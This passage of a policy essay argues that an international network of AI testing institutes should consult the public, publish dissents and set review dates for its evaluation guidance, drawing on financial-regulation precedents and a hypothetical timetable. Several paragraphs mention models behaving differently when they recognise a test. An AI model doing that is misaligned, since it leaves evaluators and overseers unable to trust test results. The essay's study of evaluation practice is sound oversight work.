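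The derivatives study contributed to a change in the leverage ratio standard. Regulators wanted more trades to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. Banks give clients access to this service and collect collateral from them, but the leverage ratio did not let banks use that collateral to reduce their measured exposure. This made the service more expensive to offer. JD Supra's *Final report on incentives to clear OTC* notes that each standard-setter was still responsible for deciding whether to amend its rules, and that the Basel Committee was consulting on two options. The Committee changed the rule in June 2019, and its *Leverage ratio treatment of client cleared derivatives* cites both its own evaluation and the joint one with the FSB.

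The main beneficiaries had been asking for this change. The FIA (2019), a derivatives trade body, said it had urged regulators to act for many years, and the World Federation of Exchanges (2019) applauded the change. The case shows that a non-binding review can change a standard, but not whether it would do so at the request of a poorly organised group.

The securitisation study was slower and changed less. In August 2023 the FSB (2023) expected to finish it around mid-2024, but the final report appeared in January 2025. The FSB (2025) concluded that the reforms had made the markets it studied more resilient, and found no strong evidence of serious side effects on lending. That may well be correct, but the FSB was judging reforms it had helped to promote, which is a good reason to involve outsiders in any similar review of the AI network.

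A fixed review date suits testing guidance better than the other three models, because every document on AI evaluation will need revision anyway. It also means outsiders don't have to show that the guidance has harmed them to get it reviewed.

### An illustration: leaving out agents and propensity

The timetable below is hypothetical. It shows how events might have run if the network had consulted the public on its decision to leave agentic and propensity tests out of the *Best Practice* document. In reality, members announced their consensus in February 2026 and completed the document in July.

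| Date | Step | What the public would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | Notice | A two-page proposal to cover only automated tests of models, with a question about what this would miss |
| Early March | End of first comment period | All the letters, with any dangerous details removed |
| Late March | Decision on scope | A page of reasons and any dissent |
| Mid-May | Draft | The full text, which evaluators could start using |
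| Mid-June | End of second comment period | All the letters |
| Late August | Final document | Guidance, replies to the main comments, and a review date |
| February 2027 | Review | A decision to keep, revise or withdraw the guidance, with reasons |

The early notice matters because a question about scope is hard to reopen once officials have written 20 pages. An evaluator might have written in March that its clients wanted tests of agents, and that the members had run a large exercise on agents the previous July. A consumer group might have cared more about whether a model tends to mislead people than about how many science questions it can answer.

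Someone could also have cited the network's own advice against the proposal. The document warns that automated scoring creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what the evaluator wants to know. Leaving out propensity tests may be an example.

The network said it excluded agents because testing them raises further questions about their reliability, the software around the model and the isolated environment in which the agent runs. It referred readers to four texts for more detail. It defined propensity tests but gave no specific reason for excluding them. Its general explanation, that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, does not fully explain this exclusion, since an evaluator could automate some propensity tests too.

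A fuller statement on propensity might have read like this invented example. Members left out propensity tests because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and nobody can yet reliably measure that recognition when the model does not express it. They considered a short section with warnings, as two commenters had proposed, but feared that newcomers would take a low rate of bad behaviour as proof of safety. They would reconsider once three institutes had obtained similar results with the same method.

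The network acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested can also distort the evaluations it does cover, and tells evaluators to report it. A critic could ask why the same instruction would not have been enough for propensity tests. The members might have a good answer, but nobody outside the network currently knows whether they considered the question.

Suppose, too, that one institute had wanted a section on agents. Under a consensus rule, it could only have given way silently or held up the whole document. If members could publish dissents, it could instead have added one, perhaps a paragraph explaining which parts of the members' own experience were ready for use. Some governments would dislike this because a document with a dissent attached looks less authoritative, but an evaluator would learn which advice all ten members supported and which was in dispute.

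For the review in February 2027, members could appoint two institutes that had not led the drafting and one outside evaluator. The reviewers would ask who had used the guidance, whether clients had mistaken a capability score for evidence of good behaviour, and whether the promised guidance on agents had appeared. If it had not, the network would have to give a new date or explain why it had dropped the subject.

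The members might still have made the same choice. Consultation would probably have changed the explanation more than the scope, at least in the first document.

### How much delay can the guidance bear?

In the illustration, consultation delays the final text by about six weeks. This delay is tolerable for advice on dividing up test questions or keeping logs, because that advice does not go out of date with each new model. It would matter more for a list of recommended benchmarks.

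The heavier procedures would take too long for tests that soon go out of date. A full IMF evaluation can take 20 months, as long as the network took after its founding to complete its first guidance. The FSB's securitisation study took 17 months.

However, people can start using a draft while consultation delays the final version, as the drafters themselves did with NIST's draft guide. If the network had published a draft in May, evaluators could have had most of the advice two months earlier. The real burden would have fallen on the institutes' staff, who would have had to read and answer the letters, and on evaluators who had to adjust when the text changed.

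Some advice cannot wait for comments. If an institute discovers that models are finding the answers to a popular test online, other evaluators need to know at once. In urgent cases, American agencies sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and invite comments afterwards. The AI network could issue interim guidance in the same way.

Comments made after guidance is issued are a weaker safeguard, because officials have already committed themselves and evaluators may have built their tests around it. It would help if interim guidance expired, perhaps after six months, unless the members reissued it with replies to the comments. The IMF's overdue actions suggest that busy officials would miss some of these dates, so expired guidance should stay online with a clear label.

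The network could choose between procedures by adapting its own advice on software, which recommends version numbers that distinguish error corrections, smaller additions and major design changes. Members could correct an error in their guidance without consulting anyone and issue urgent additions on an interim basis. They would consult in advance when they choose a new subject or leave one out.

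The members' next guidance would be a good test of this because it will cover agents, for which they have already said that methods are less settled. If they published a two-page note on the guidance's scope now, outsiders could comment before the drafting has gone far.
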